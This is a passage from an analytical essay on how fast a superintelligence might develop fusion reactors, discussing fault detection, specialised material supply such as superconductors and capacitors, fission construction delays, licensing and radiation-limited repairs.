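Faults also take longer to find as a product improves. The proposal's author gave the example of medicine, where doctors soon notice a treatment that kills patients at once but may take ten years to notice one that causes cancer. The critic replied that a new instrument can end the wait. With a gene sequencer, doctors could see damage to a patient's DNA long before a tumour appeared. Reactors pose a similar problem. Robots that practised on warehouses would learn to avoid crooked walls, but not gradual damage to a reactor's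 steel. A better way to detect that damage early might be more useful than a million robots.

The proposal therefore looks more useful for the second reactor than for the first. In the model, it would cut building time in every round but do little to reduce the number of rounds needed to find a design that works.

### Supplies, licences and safety

A common objection to fast industrial growth is that raw materials would run short. Those who reject this objection reply that societies have spent only a small share of their income on raw materials for at least the past few hundred years, which suggests that shortages weren't holding growth back. A faster-growing economy would also have more labour and machinery for mining. But the record covers only past growth, perhaps a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 since farming began. It would be surprising if shortages stopped the next tenfold increase, but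 much less surprising if they stopped a thousandfold increase.

A single reactor would use a tiny fraction of the world's steel and copper, so the supply of specialised materials matters more. To supply ITER's magnets, manufacturers had to raise world production of one superconductor, niobium-tin, from about 15 tonnes a year to about 100. Helion needs high-voltage semiconductor switches, and it makes its own capacitors, which store the energy for each pulse. Its Polaris machine uses enough capacitors to fill 150 shipping containers. A superintelligence could order such parts early or redesign the machine to avoid them, but if a test then showed that the design was wrong, the project might have to wait for different parts.

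Familiar technology doesn't guarantee quick construction either. In Ontario, builders are working on the first BWRX-300, a small fission reactor of a long-established type. The owner once said it could be ready as early as 2028, and later set a date of October 2030. In November 2026 it announced that the reactor would miss that date and exceed its budget of C$7.7 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *OPG* (2026). It blamed unfinished engineering work on the new design, which was holding up builders and suppliers. The reactor's designer also pointed to inflation and other market conditions. A superintelligence should be able to remove delays caused by unfinished engineering, so today's construction times for new reactors are probably a poor guide to how quickly they could be built.

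Licensing has so far delayed fusion less than many people might expect. US regulators treat fusion machines more like particle accelerators than like fission reactors. Helion broke ground for its Orion plant in 2025 and received its main licences from Washington State in June 2026 (Shanahan, 2026, *US company gets approval to build the world's first fusion power plant*). By then it had completed an assembly building and offices, and the licences allowed it to start on the generator building. Regulators might be slower if a company wanted to change its reactor every few months, because each change could affect the safety case. SpaceX had to wait about seven months between its first two Starship flights, partly for a Federal Aviation Administration investigation. Governments may also hesitate to let an AI direct factories that double every year, since whoever controlled them could soon outproduce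 everyone else.

Safety limits the pace even without regulators. SpaceX can let an uncrewed rocket explode over the sea and fly another three months later. But once a fusion machine has run on deuterium and tritium, its inner parts are radioactive and its surfaces hold tritium. People can't go in to replace a bad component, so each repair needs remote tools, and a major redesign may mean starting again with a new machine. Capable robots would make this work much faster. Operators can also test for faults with ordinary hydrogen first, which leaves the machine clean enough for people to enter. But a hydrogen plasma produces no fusion heat, so operators can't learn from it how a plasma will behave once fusion reactions keep it hot.
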